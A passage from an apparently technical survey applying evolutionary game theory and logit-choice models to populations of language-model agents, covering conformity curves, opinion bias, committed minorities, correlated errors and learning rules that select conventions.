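Yet GPT-4o can read long lists when that is the task. De Marzo and colleagues asked the models which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. On nearly even sequences, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time with 51 letters and 76% of the time with 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80% with 501 letters, although it barely followed majorities. Itkin also found no decline when GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common. The older models could apparently count but did not do so reliably when asked for their own opinion. Providing the totals would fix that too, so Itkin's experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

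A constant β maintains a majority in a group of any size but does not guarantee full agreement. At DeepSeek-chat's value of 1.9, about 3% of agents dissent at any moment, so a group much larger than 45 will nearly always contain at least one dissenter. Itkin counts a group as failing only when β drops below 1, so Itkin's size limits for the older models, 900 to 1,600 agents, are mostly higher than the original ones.

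For models that never err against a majority, either consensus is absorbing, so the long-run theory cannot select between them.

### Opinions that agents prefer

Real opinions are rarely as neutral as "k" and "z". In their 2026 study of conformity, De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control against gun rights to pizza against pasta, and nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT families. The set-up was otherwise much the same, usually with 50 agents. The curve now needed a second number:

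P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh β(m + h)].

The bias h has the same effect as a shift in the majority. If h is 0.1, an agent facing an even split chooses as an unbiased agent would if 55% of the others supported the first opinion. Once rescaled for β and h, the measurements for almost all models and pairs fell on a single curve.

A large initial majority can sometimes override the bias. When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to self-identification from an even split. When 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, runs ended on either opinion, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed there. Groups of the same model always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents also always moved away from "biological sex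 classification".

Whether a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against depends on the resting points, the solutions of

m = tanh β(m + h).

If β is above 1 and h is small, there are three solutions, an unstable one between two stable ones, as in the file-format game at low noise. As h grows, the unstable solution approaches the stable one on the disfavoured side until they merge and vanish. At that point the curve just touches the line it used to cross, so its slope there is exactly 1. Combining this condition with the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can get stuck:

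h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Physicists call this limit the spinodal boundary. It is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so agents who follow the majority more closely can get stuck against a stronger bias. Kreindler and Young's critical noise level for the file-format game marks the same boundary.

More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini, the model behind the study's figure for ChatGPT. To test the boundary, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started ten runs per pair with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay on the disfavoured side, and groups outside it returned to the favoured opinion.

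The study calls the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite of the opinion they would have chosen from an even start. For some pairs, the opinion they are stuck on could be the better one, and for pizza and pasta the choice hardly matters. The danger is that testing single agents, or groups that start evenly split, would not reveal which opinions a group can get stuck on.

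β and h also depend on the prompt. Five versions of it all produced the same kind of curve, but the two values shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. Larger groups of these models are therefore at least as likely to get stuck as smaller ones, whereas the older models' majorities weakened as groups grew.

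### Committed agents and the group's memory

A committed minority can push a group from one resting point to the other. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed. In a group choosing between renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 committed agents shifted the others only while the committed agents were present.

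The researchers also changed the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of committed agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before, an effect called hysteresis. The agents had no memory, so the only record of the past was the list of current opinions.

The curve gives the number of committed agents needed. If there are z committed agents for every ordinary one, all on side s (1 or −1), the average opinion M of the whole group, committed agents included, comes to rest where

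M = tanh β(M + h) + z(s − M).

The group tips when the resting point on its current side disappears. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, six committed agents can move 50 ordinary agents to the side the ordinary agents favour, but it takes 15 to move them to the other side. The observed tipping points across all models clustered around the predicted ones.

### The curve as a potential game

These agents receive no rewards, but they choose as if they did. Each agent holds opinion +1 or −1. Suppose it gains 1/N for every other agent who agrees with it and loses 1/N for every one who disagrees, and also gains h for holding +1 or loses h for holding −1. In a large group, an agent then gains 2(m + h) more from opinion +1 than from −1, where m is the group's average opinion. Applying the logit rule to this difference gives the measured curve.

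This game has the exact potential

Φ(m) = N(m²/2 + hm).

To check this, suppose one agent switches from −1 to +1, which raises m by 2/N. The potential rises by 2(m + 1/N + h). The term m + 1/N is the sum of the other agents' opinions divided by N, because it leaves out the switching agent's own −1. The rise in the potential therefore equals the agent's gain.

The agents also revise one at a time, so the Gibbs formula applies. The potential at full agreement is N(½ + h) on one side and N(½ − h) on the other. The bias favours the side with the higher potential, so the sign of h alone determines which consensus is stochastically stable. The strength of conformity and the starting point do not matter.

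This conclusion depends on how the noise vanishes. It holds when h is part of the payoff, because a growing β then multiplies both the bias and the pull of the majority. If instead the agents' preference at an even split stayed fixed at, say, 60–40 while they followed majorities ever more closely, the odds between the two consensus states would approach a fixed number rather than grow without limit. Both states would then be stochastically stable. In a group of 50, the odds would still approach several hundred million to one in favour of the preferred side, so the distinction matters little in practice.

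The long-run shares can be computed from any measured curve, even if it is not exactly a tanh, when there are two opinions, agents revise one at a time and each agent sees all the others. The calculation compares moves up and down, as it did with three agents. If the curve is a tanh, there is also a simple potential, and two numbers describe the whole curve. The curve measures only how much more one opinion attracts an agent than the other, not whether the agents would be better off in one consensus, so the idea of a payoff-dominant convention has no meaning here.

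### How long the disfavoured opinion lasts

Take a group with β = 2 and h = 0.1, well inside the boundary of 0.27. The resting points are:

| Resting point m | Share supporting the favoured opinion | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 98.7% | yes |
| −0.203 | 39.8% | no |
| −0.930 | 3.5% | yes |

A group that starts evenly split will usually move to the favoured side, but a large group that starts with fewer than 40% on that side will usually move to the other.

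The Gibbs formula gives the long-run odds between the two sides. With 50 agents, the potentials at full agreement are 30 and 20, so at β = 2 the favoured consensus is e²⁰ times as common as the other. Each side also includes states with a few dissenters. These states add proportionally more to the disfavoured side, where the agents' bias works against the majority, which lowers the odds to about e¹⁹, or 180 million to one.

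For the group to leave the disfavoured side, support for the favoured opinion has to rise from 3.5% to about 40%, while most revisions push it back down. How rare this is depends on the potential and on the number of ways to choose which agents dissent. Together, these make the expected wait grow as exp(0.158N), where N is the number of agents. The exponent is 7.9 for 50 agents and 79 for 500. The time the group spends moving around within its basin and near the 40% point lengthens the wait by a further factor of about 8. In the table, a round is N revisions.

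| Agents | Long-run odds for the favoured side | Average wait to leave the other side | The wait at one round a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁸ to 1 | 21,000 rounds | two weeks |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 1 | 50 million rounds | a century |
| 500 | 10⁸³ to 1 | 10³⁵ rounds | 10²⁹ years |

For 50 agents, the wait is about a million calls to the model, which a patient experimenter could run. For 100 agents, it is too many to run. Both the odds and the wait grow exponentially with the number of agents, so adding agents makes the long-run prediction more certain but less relevant to any run of practical length. This measured system has the order-of-limits problem, because the formula can describe the agents exactly and still predict the wrong opinion for as long as anyone will run them.

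Errors take longer to undo a consensus when agents have a stronger tendency to follow the majority, which β measures. If β rises from 2 to 3 and the bias stays the same, a group of 50 agents takes about 2 trillion rounds instead of 21,000. De Marzo and colleagues found that within each of three model families, the larger model usually had the higher β. If that trend continues, errors will be even less likely to undo a consensus in groups of more capable models.

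The exact waiting times are unreliable. If the true β is 10% higher than the estimate, the wait is about 30 times as long for 50 agents and about 10¹⁵ times as long for 500. The wait also depends on how often agents break from a near-unanimous group, which is 1% to 3% of the time in this example and takes many trials to measure well. The boundary and the resting points are much less sensitive, and they are what a developer needs for a group that runs for a month. Such a group is predicted to stay on the side where it starts unless committed agents or some other outside push moves it.

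### What makes the agents err

The sampling temperature controls how randomly the software draws each word from the model's probabilities. When De Marzo and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 with two models and three opinion pairs, the curves barely moved. If temperature were the only source of noise, this change would have divided β by five. Their earlier study had also found no substantial change between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0.

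The randomness may come from the prompt instead. Each agent saw the others under new random names and in a new random order. If a model's answer to almost any given list is fixed but depends on the list's details, its choices will look random to someone who knows only the totals. This would match Blume and Durlauf's derivation of the logit rule from influences the modeller cannot see. If so, a developer could not eliminate the errors by lowering the temperature.

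Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found a much larger effect. The paper uses the same tanh rule to describe small groups of agents that see one another's answers and all revise in every round. Ten agents built stock portfolios, and six judged which of two AI-written responses was better. At a temperature of 0.1, a modest initial bias, such as one towards American stocks, became a consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and above, the groups resisted the bias better. In some cases, changing the temperature by about 0.1 made a sharp difference.

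The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Okawa varied the temperature up to 1.5, and the agents saw short lists of answers with less random variation between calls, so sampling would supply more of the noise. Whatever the reason, researchers can't use the sampling temperature as the theory's noise level without measuring β at each setting.

### Memory, networks and mixed groups

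The close fit comes from a simple setting in which agents have no memory or payoffs, every agent sees all the others, and each group runs on one model. Changing these conditions can keep groups from getting stuck. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026), agents with memories met in pairs under instructions that rewarded matching, and their average behaviour returned towards its original level after committed agents left.

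In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 communities in which each agent saw only some of the others. Most communities had 32 agents, and each discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own background or expertise and exchanged short arguments with some agents marked as friendly and others marked as unfriendly. They fitted a logit rule in which friendly agents pull an agent towards their opinion and unfriendly agents push it away.

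The rule often predicted poorly when it used a single β for both friendly and unfriendly ties. On a scale where always predicting that an agent will keep its opinion scores 50%, it scored only 54% for Llama 3.1 8B on political statements and 51% for Qwen3.5 9B on mathematics. Fitting the strengths of the two kinds of tie separately raised the scores to between 75% and 86% across four models. Agents moved toward their friends' opinions more strongly than they moved away from those of unfriendly agents, which favours consensus over a lasting split.

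This richer rule would still have a potential if the agents revised one at a time, because all ties are mutual and all agents share the same fitted strengths, but in the main experiments they revised at the same time. Repeated runs with the same agents, network and question often developed differently, so the rule predicts how common each kind of outcome is better than it predicts the outcome for a particular group.

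Groups that combine models can also follow such curves. El and colleagues put 32 GPT-5.6 agents and 32 DeepSeek V4 Flash agents in one community, and their rule scored about 80% on new questions. Okawa combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek in groups of three and found weaker consensus than in single-model groups. The strengths measured in single-model groups predicted the behavior of the mixed groups well. Each model has its own S-shaped curve, and averaging them gives a flatter one, so a majority is harder to sustain. But the Gibbs formula does not cover groups whose agents conform to different degrees.

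In Okawa's test of gender stereotypes, the GPT-4.1 models had a negative conformity strength, meaning that they leaned away from the majority. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) adds that an agent's response to several neighbours can't be predicted from the influence of a single one. A developer who wants to use the curve therefore has to measure it with the same models and prompt that will be used in deployment, and show each agent the same information about the others that it will see there.

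## Whether AI agents meet the theory's assumptions, 2025 to 2026

A curve measured in one group shows how agents respond to a majority in that setting, but the long-run theory makes further assumptions. Its closed formula requires a reversible process, and its tree method requires agents with limited memory. Both assume that the agents' decision rule stays the same over time and that agents make errors independently. The logit rule also assumes that agents make an error less often the more payoff they lose by it. Since 2025, researchers have tested some of these assumptions on language models, but seldom in a population that could settle into a convention.

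### Reversibility in one agent and in many

In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025), Song, Cao and colleagues tested detailed balance on single agents that keep rewriting their own output. In the simplest task, the agent sees a word whose letters add up to 100 (counting A as 1 and Z as 26), such as WIZARDS, and has to reply with another, such as BUZZY. In 20,000 attempts each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13. GPT-5 Nano produced 645, which was enough for Kolmogorov's test. In 140 sets of three words, the researchers observed moves in both directions between every pair. For each set, the product of the probabilities around the loop was the same in both directions, within sampling error.

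A second agent rewrote mathematical formulas to fit a set of data, using several language models. It made 50,228 moves among 7,484 formulas. If such a process satisfies detailed balance, every formula f has a potential V(f) such that

log [P(f→g) / P(g→f)] = V(f) − V(g).

The sign follows the convention in physics, so the agent tends towards low values of V. Song and colleagues chose the values of V that minimize the sum of P(f→g) × exp(−[V(f) − V(g)]/2) over all moves, which penalizes frequent moves towards a higher potential. With these values, the two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92.

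Some correlation was inevitable, because the researchers had fitted V to the same data. To find out how much, they replaced the target of each move with a random one and refitted V. They also simulated moves that obey detailed balance by construction, so that only sampling error kept the correlation below 1.

| Agent | Random targets | Observed | Detailed balance by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
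| Formulas, several models | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Strings of random numbers, GPT-5 Nano | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

Agents that rewrite meaningful text come close to detailed balance, but they deviate from it by more than sampling error explains. The agent that worked with random numbers failed the test.

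A convention depends on the joint state of many agents, and a population can fail the test even if each of its members passes. Suppose again that three agents sit in a ring and each copies the name used by the next. If two of them keep their names fixed, the third only switches back and forth between two names, so its process is reversible. Yet the three agents together go round some loops of joint states e^(2β) times as often in one direction as in the other. In those loops two agents take turns moving, which cannot happen in a chain with only one agent.

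The test is hardly necessary for groups like those that De Marzo and colleagues studied, because identical agents always form a reversible process when they choose between two options one at a time and respond only to how many agents have chosen each. The test would be informative for networks, groups that mix models, and agents with memory, but nobody seems to have applied it to the joint state of such a group. The closed formula would not apply to a group that failed the test, but the tree method still would.

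### Memory and planning

Itkin measured how far back one model looks. DeepSeek received a controlled history of the positions it had met in past interactions and then updated its own attitude, a. Itkin fitted the change in attitude as

change in a = Σ_τ K(τ) × (p_τ − a),

where p_τ is the position the agent met τ interactions ago and K(τ) is the weight it gives to that position. The current interaction had a weight of 0.27, and the earlier ones together had 47% of that, or about 0.13. An agent at 0 whose recent partners were all at 1 would therefore move to about 0.40, and earlier partners would account for a third of the move. The weights vanished after a few interactions.

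A memory this short suits the tree method, because only the last few interactions need to be added to the state, as in Young's adaptive play. But Itkin measured attitude changes in a single model, and a model playing a coordination game may weight the past differently.

The theory also assumes that agents do not plan ahead. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play 38 games, most of them for ten rounds, and told the models how many rounds there would be. Some of the games resembled the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In these games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly always in round one and 57% of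 the time in round ten.

Coordination games give players no such reason to change in the last round, since a player who abandons the convention loses payoff at once. But the theory assumes that agents follow a rule that doesn't depend on the round number, so a developer who wants to use it should check whether agents behave differently if they know when the run will end.

### How closely errors follow payoffs

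The experiments on majorities had no payoffs, so their logit curves do not show whether agents avoid errors that would lose them a lot of payoff. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested this in all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. For each game, it calculated how much more one action earns than the other against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action, which is the comparison that defines risk dominance.

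The choices of Llama 3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5 followed a logit curve with β of about 2 per point of payoff, roughly twice the value for people. When both actions earned the same, the models chose at random. If this β also applied to the file-format game, where format 2 earns 0.5 more in that comparison, 73% of agents without any experience would choose format 2. The other 27% would choose format 1, far below the 60% threshold, so the population would move to convention 2.

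The fourth model, GPT-OSS, reasons before it answers. Its choices looked more like those of an agent who expects the opponent to reply to an imagined coin-tosser, and who chooses the best response to that reply. In the 18 games with two equilibria, it coordinated in 44% to 56% of pairings, about as often as people, while the other three models coordinated in 17% to 33%. Agents who reply to an imagined coin-tosser can mismatch systematically, for example when each prefers a different convention and both choose their own favourite.

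*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns against moving fitted values of β from one game to another. β multiplies payoffs, so if a model behaves the same way whether payoffs are written in dollars or cents, the β fitted in cents will be one hundredth of the β fitted in dollars. Such a model has no single β to carry over. A fitted β also combines the model's response to payoffs with the randomness that the sampling temperature adds.

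The logit rule fits less well in games where agents have to predict a more complicated opponent. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six OpenAI models in 12 games that people had played in an earlier experiment. They fitted a logit equilibrium, in which each player follows the logit rule against the other's actual mix of actions. The average distance between predicted and observed play (zero for a perfect fit) was 0.243 for pairs of models and 0.009 for people. The people had played many rounds and could learn what others did, while the models had no such experience. The models may therefore have followed the logit rule but with wrong expectations about how their opponents would play.

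### Stag hunts and teams

In *Be Careful Who You Trust* by Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), groups of two to five agents played a stag hunt and announced their choices in turn. An agent who hunted stag received 4 if enough others did so and nothing otherwise, while an agent who hunted hare always received 2. The software reversed the announced and executed choices of some agents without notifying the others.

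The researchers compared each honest choice with a simple rule. Under this rule, an agent treats the share of stag announcements so far as the probability that any other agent will hunt stag, then chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. The agents' choices matched the rule 83% of the time, or 85% when the rule also took account of earlier rounds. Six of the seven models became more likely to hunt stag as the visible share of stag announcements moved above the rule's cutoff. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the rule only about 62% of the time.

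This is evidence that most models respond to payoffs and to what others do, but it does not test risk dominance well. In the setting the study examines most closely, the hunt succeeds if at least three of the five agents choose stag. If the other four choose between stag and hare by coin toss, stag earns an average of 4 × 11/16 = 2.75, compared with 2 for hare, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. If all five are needed, stag earns an average of only 0.25 and hare is risk-dominant. The runs also lasted at most four rounds, and the prompt included an instruction to help the group coordinate on the "best equilibrium", which may have encouraged agents to hunt stag in any setting.

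*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) explicitly applied Blume's theorem to language models. Six agents running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. A team's value rose with the range of its skills and fell with its size, and its members shared that value equally. One agent could move per round, for up to 30 rounds. The outcome was stable if no agent wanted to join another team or work alone.

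With a plain prompt, 41.8% of runs ended in a stable arrangement. This rose to 58.4% with a general instruction to reason step by step, and to 73.2% with a prompt that guided agents through skills, value and coordination costs. Agents' consistency in answering the same comparison rose from 64% with the plain prompt to 86% with the guided one. Changing only the prompt, with the same payoffs and models, can therefore make agents err much less often.

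Guo and colleagues derived a lower bound of 35% for the third prompt from Blume's result that logit agents concentrate on the states with the highest potential. The observed 73.2% is compatible with that bound but hardly tests the theorem, because Blume's result concerns which stable state prevails in the long run, while the experiment counted runs that ended in any stable state. Blume's theorem also requires an exact potential, whereas Guo and colleagues assume only that the total value of all teams rises whenever an agent gains by moving. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer had shown that under this weaker condition logit agents may not settle on equilibria at all.

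### The missing test of risk dominance

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a large population of language-model agents selects the risk-dominant convention when another convention has a higher payoff. Affonso's study included two stag hunts, but the agents played them in pairs for ten rounds. The naming experiments used larger groups, but every name had the same payoff.

The file-format game would be a clean test. If format 2 earned 0 instead of 2 in a mismatch, the payoffs in both conventions would stay the same, but the convention predicted by the theory would change from 2 to 1. A researcher could run both versions with the same model and prompt, starting some groups in each convention. The groups would have to be small and fairly noisy, or they would never leave the convention they started in.

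The result could also depend on the agents' attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), which includes an example with the same payoffs as the file-format game, shows that in large populations, sufficiently risk-averse agents select convention 2 and sufficiently risk-seeking agents select convention 1. Affonso found that 20 of the 25 models took very few risks in games such as chicken. If they were equally cautious in a coordination game, that would favour convention 2.

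### Errors that agents share

Copies of one model have the same training and often read the same text, so they may make the same mistake at the same time. Researchers have measured this for models that judge or classify texts. If the errors of n votes have an average correlation of ρ, the votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it.

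*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked the same model the same question ten times for each of 21 combinations of model and prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten different models as judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine.

| Votes | Average correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
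| One answer from each of ten models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| One answer from each of nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Mixing models helps, but less than one might expect. In the study with ten judges, errors remained correlated across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

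These errors were made on questions with a correct answer, and agents may leave a convention for other reasons. The correlations also depend on all agents reading the same text. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents answered one at a time and each saw the others in a new random order, so their errors may have been close to independent. Agents that all receive the same announcement or tool output are more likely to make correlated errors.

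The theory's predictions change if agents share even a small fraction of their errors. Suppose 100 agents in the file-format game all revise in every period, start in convention 1 and err 1% of the time. If they err independently, at least 41 must err in the same period to break up the convention, which takes about 10⁵⁴ periods on average. Now suppose that one error in a hundred comes from a misreading that affects everyone at once. Each agent still errs 1% of the time, but all of them switch together once in 10,000 periods, so the average wait falls from about 10⁵⁴ periods to about 10,000.

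The correlation between two agents' errors in this example is only about 0.01, one twentieth of the lowest average in the table. But the correlation alone does not determine the wait. If each misreading affected only 20 agents, several misreadings would have to coincide, as with Young's shared ideas. A developer therefore needs to know how many agents one misreading can affect, which pairwise correlations do not show.

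When a single misreading can switch every agent to the other convention, the share of time the population spends in each convention over the long run depends on how often such misreadings occur in each, not on payoffs. If they are twice as common in convention 2 as in convention 1, the population spends two thirds of its time in convention 1.

Adding agents does not remove the errors they share. Itkin fitted a model to DeepSeek's choices about household spending in a simulated economy, then ran populations of agents that misperceived the economic signal. When each agent misperceived it independently, the effect on the population's average shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When everyone in a community shared the same misperception, the effect stayed the same however many agents there were, and it shrank only when Itkin added communities. *Who Is Really Playing?*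 (2026) goes further and treats the language models as the players, each guiding a share of the population, so a thousand agents that run on three models count as three players.

### Deviations that spread

Agents may also pick up deviations from one another. Liu and colleagues estimate that in their stag hunts, an honest agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to hunt stag if all the earlier announcements had been for stag than if none had. The software had reversed some of those announcements, so a false report could influence later agents. But this association does not prove that the announcements caused the choices.

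The theory already relies on deviations spreading from neighbour to neighbour for fast selection on a ring, where each neighbour follows because it gains by doing so. If agents also copied deviations that had not succeeded, a developer who assumed that they copy only successful ones would underestimate how far a deviation spreads.

### When the models and the population change

The theory assumes that agents follow one rule indefinitely, but developers replace models every few months. Affonso compared how often successive models cooperate. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. At Google, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Part of OpenAI's decline may be due to model size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini ones and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Success in coordination games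 varied much less, between 62% and 85% across all 25 models. But two models that coordinate equally often may still prefer different conventions, as the naming experiments showed.

A model update matters most when selection is slow. In the earlier example with β = 2 and a small bias, a group of 50 needed about two weeks to leave the disfavoured opinion, so it would usually do so before an update, but a group of 100 needed a century. The larger group's model would change hundreds of times before errors moved the group to the favoured opinion, so the long-run shares under any one model would never apply.

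After a model update, agents can inherit an existing convention from the record of past choices if it is also stable for the new model, even if they would not have chosen it themselves. If it is not stable, they may abandon it at once, as groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the name Q. An update that reaches all agents on the same day can also act like a shared error.

Users may also replace agents one by one with others that earn more. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined this in a game in which players contribute to a common target and risk losing what they kept if the group misses it. It measured how much each model earned in different groups and calculated which model would spread. When the population was a single group, Qwen3-235B would spread because it contributed least and so earned more than the others in the group. In larger populations, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would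 spread instead if the risk was moderate or high. Removing one of the candidate models could also change which model spread, much as adding a third file format changed which convention prevailed.

Populations of agents can also grow quickly, and Sandholm and Pauzner's theorem implies that growth can preserve the first convention indefinitely. Nobody seems to have tested this with language models.

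There is even less evidence from outside the laboratory. Feng and colleagues observed norms on MoltBook, but it is unclear how much of the activity came from people. To estimate how often such agents deviate, a researcher would have to know which model wrote each post and what it had read beforehand. No field study appears to have measured deviation rates this way, or to have followed a population of agents long enough to see errors replace one convention with another.

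## Learning rules built to select an outcome, 2012 to 2026

Bergin and Lipman showed that any convention can be stochastically stable under some pattern of mistake rates. This is a problem for theorists who want to predict what a population will do, but it is useful to engineers who write the agents' learning rule, because they also decide when agents deviate. Marden and Shamma had already adapted the logit rule for groups of machines, but their versions still select the convention with the highest potential, which in the file-format game is the one with the lower payoff. Later designs can select the convention with the higher payoff.

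### Content and discontent agents

Two early designs circulated as working papers in 2010 and 2011 and appeared in journals in 2012 and 2014. Their agents see only their own payoffs and need not know what the others do, or even that there are others. Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, gave each agent a usual action, a payoff it expects from that action, and a "mood", which is a setting that determines how it searches:

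- A content agent almost always plays its usual action. With a small probability ε it tries another, and if that one pays more, it may adopt it.
- A content agent becomes discontent if its payoff falls for two periods in a row although it did nothing different.
- A discontent agent picks an action at random in every period. It settles on that action and becomes content with probability ε^F(u), where u is the payoff it has just received. F falls as u rises, so agents settle more readily on high payoffs.

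Suppose two agents play the file-format game with F(u) = 0.2 − 0.04u. Breaking up either convention takes two experiments in a row by one agent, so that the other's payoff falls twice. The resistance is therefore 2 for both conventions, but they differ in how easily the agents settle on them afterwards. To settle on format 1, both agents must accept a payoff of 4, which has probability ε^0.04 × ε^0.04 = ε^0.08. To settle on format 2, both must accept a payoff of 3, which has probability ε^0.16. As ε shrinks, settling on format 1 becomes far more likely than settling on format 2, so the rule selects format 1.

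This works without a potential because discontent agents respond to the level of their payoff, whereas logit agents respond to the difference between two payoffs. Discontent agents settle independently, so their probabilities of settling multiply and the exponents add. The total payoff therefore determines which outcome is easiest to enter, and every game has a total payoff. The process is not reversible, but the tree method still applies.

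Pradelski and Young proved that if a game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, their rule selects the equilibrium of this kind with the highest total payoff. If the game has no such equilibrium, the rule selects an outcome that combines a high total payoff with a low temptation to deviate. The theorem requires that no group of agents be cut off from the influence of the rest.

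Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, used a simpler rule that selects the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if that outcome is not an equilibrium. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a content agent experiments with probability ε^c, where c is larger than the number of agents. Whenever its action or payoff changes, it stays content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1/2 each, two defectors get 1/3 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 2/3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Settling on mutual cooperation has a resistance of 1, compared with 4/3 for every other outcome, so the agents cooperate in the long run. Pradelski and Young's rule would select mutual defection, the only equilibrium.

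One intended use is a wind farm, where each turbine disturbs the air reaching the others in ways engineers understand poorly. If each turbine's payoff is the power it generates, maximizing the total payoff also maximizes the farm's total power.

One-way influence can make this rule fail too. Marden and colleagues give an example in which the first agent affects the second, but the second does not affect the first. The first agent settles on the action it prefers because the harm to the second does not reduce its own payoff. An outcome with a total payoff of 3/4 can therefore persist even though another has a total of 1.

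The selection is also slow. Under Pradelski and Young's conditions, the resistances of settling on two equilibria differ by less than 1/2. Leaving constant factors aside, ε must be about 1 in 10,000 or less to favor the selected equilibrium by 100 to 1. At ε of 1 in 10,000, leaving either equilibrium takes about 100 million periods. With the mild slope in the example above, ε would have to be about 10⁻²⁵ for the same odds. The rule of Marden and colleagues is also slow, and it gets slower as the group grows. With ten agents and ε at 10%, a content agent experiments less than once in ten billion periods.

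### Agents that seek or avoid risk

A designer can also change how agents evaluate payoffs and leave their mistakes alone. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, an agent evaluates an uncertain payoff as

(1/r) × ln(average of exp(r × payoff)),

where r measures its attitude to risk. When r is positive, high payoffs count for more and the agent seeks risk. When r is negative, low payoffs count for more and the agent avoids it. At r = 0 the formula becomes the ordinary average.

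Against a partner who is equally likely to use either format, a risk-neutral agent values format 1 at 2 and format 2 at 2.5, as before. At r = 1 the values are 3.3 and 2.6, so the agent chooses format 1. At r = −1 they are 0.7 and 2.4, so it chooses format 2 by a wide margin. The share of the population that must use format 1 before it becomes the better choice is

(e^(3r) − 1) / (e^(4r) − e^(2r) + e^(3r) − 1).

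| r | Share needed for format 1 | Selected, equally likely mistakes | Selected, logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 89% | Convention 2 | Convention 2 |
| 0 | 60% | Convention 2 | Convention 2 |
| 0.35 | 48% | Convention 1 | Convention 2 |
| 1 | 29% | Convention 1 | Convention 1 |

In a large population, convention 1 wins once r exceeds about 0.28 if all mistakes are equally likely, and about 0.42 under the logit rule. The logit threshold is higher because agents face no uncertainty when everyone agrees, so the first agent to leave convention 2 still loses 3, and the first to leave convention 1 still loses 2, whatever their attitude to risk. Both thresholds depend on the units of payoff, and doubling every payoff would halve them.

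Risk attitudes matter because format 1 has the highest payoff while format 2 has the better worst case. If format 2 also earned nothing in a mismatch, the learning rule would select convention 1 at every value of r. Even at r = 1, a population that starts in convention 2 can leave it only after 29% of its members make mistakes, so a large population still takes a very long time to switch.

### More partners and unreliable messages

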